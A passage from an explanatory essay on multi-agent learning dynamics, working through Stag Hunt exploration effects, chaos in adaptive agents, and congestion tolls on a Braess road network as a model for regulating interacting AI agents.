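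Agents that do settle may still end up at a worse equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study agents that sometimes try options that look inferior, in case they turn out to be better. In one of their examples, the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both go after a stag and 1.5 each if both go after hares. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. The game is in equilibrium when both hunters make the same choice.

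Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 60% likely to do the same. Exploration pushes both hunters towards choosing at random, and at some point a tiny increase in exploration makes the stag equilibrium disappear. Both then switch to hares and keep hunting them even after they stop exploring, because neither gains by returning to the stag alone. Their payoffs have halved, but the game and its equilibria are the same as at the start, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are unchanged.

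In this game, enough exploration by just one hunter can cause the switch. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in other games both the loss and the gain from exploration can be arbitrarily large. Where the safer equilibrium is also the better one, exploration moves agents out of the worse one.

They prove that, in a class of games that includes the routing games above, agents settle if they adjust continuously rather than once a day. The drivers' swings therefore come from reacting in large steps, not from learning itself.

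Hammond and colleagues caution that most work on the subject uses small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. In early 2025, they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. More recent findings don't clearly show chaos arising from agents adapting to each other. The song recommendations were unpredictable, but unpredictability alone doesn't make them chaotic in the mathematical sense. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) does report chaotic dynamics in language models, but traces them to rounding errors in a model's own calculations.

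### Tolls for drivers who keep learning

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators of the most important systems might pause interactions, restrict how much and how often agents update, or stop them from all updating at once. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact, through technical restrictions or "methods akin to congestion pricing". They do not develop the pricing idea, but the Braess network shows how such a price could work.

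Under the best plan for the 4,000 drivers, each variable road carries 2,250 cars, and an extra car delays them by 22.5 minutes in total. Suppose drivers pay a toll worth 22.5 minutes to them on each variable road. A driver on an old route then spends 22.5 minutes on the variable road and 45 on the fixed road, and pays one toll, for a total equivalent to 90 minutes. A driver who takes the link spends 22.5 minutes on each of the two variable roads and pays two tolls, which also adds up to 90. Nobody gains by switching routes, and selfish drivers carry out the best plan without having to share their costs as in D3C.

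Counting the toll, however, each driver's cost is equivalent to 90 minutes, more than the 80 minutes the journey takes with no toll. Drivers benefit only if they get the money back. The tolls raise the equivalent of 101,250 minutes, or 25.31 per driver. If everyone values time equally and receives the same refund, each driver's net cost is 64.69 minutes, slightly less than the 65 minutes before the link opened. Equal refunds also make the best plan fair, because the 500 drivers who get home early pay two tolls but get back the same amount as everyone else.

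Chotibut and colleagues' learning rule works for three routes as well as two, though they don't study tolls. If each minute, or its equivalent in tolls, cuts a route's share by 8%, small departures from the best plan die out and the fixed toll works. Above about 11%, these departures grow. At 18%, about 84% of drivers end up taking one old route one day and the other the next, and the average journey takes about 78 minutes.

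Without the toll, even these fast learners would settle into the 80-minute journey, because the route over the link is always the quickest. The toll removes that advantage and creates a balance between routes that drivers can overshoot, so it saves fast learners about two minutes instead of fifteen.

Adjusting the toll to each day's traffic makes matters worse. If the toll equals the delay that an extra car would have caused that day, a crowded road becomes more expensive as well as slower, and drivers react twice as strongly. The 8% learners, who settled under the fixed toll, now swing between the old routes too, and their journeys average about 76 minutes. Staggering the updates is more promising. With the toll fixed and only a random half of the drivers reconsidering their route each day, small departures from the best plan die out even among the 18% learners.

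All of this keeps the number of drivers constant, whereas Hammond and colleagues propose pricing to reduce the number of interacting agents. An equal toll on the two identical roads would not affect the choice between them, so the 6,000 drivers would keep swinging from one to the other. But if the toll persuaded 1,300 of them to stay at home, the remaining 4,700 would be below the threshold of 4,800 and would settle. To set such a toll, a regulator would have to know how fast the agents learn.
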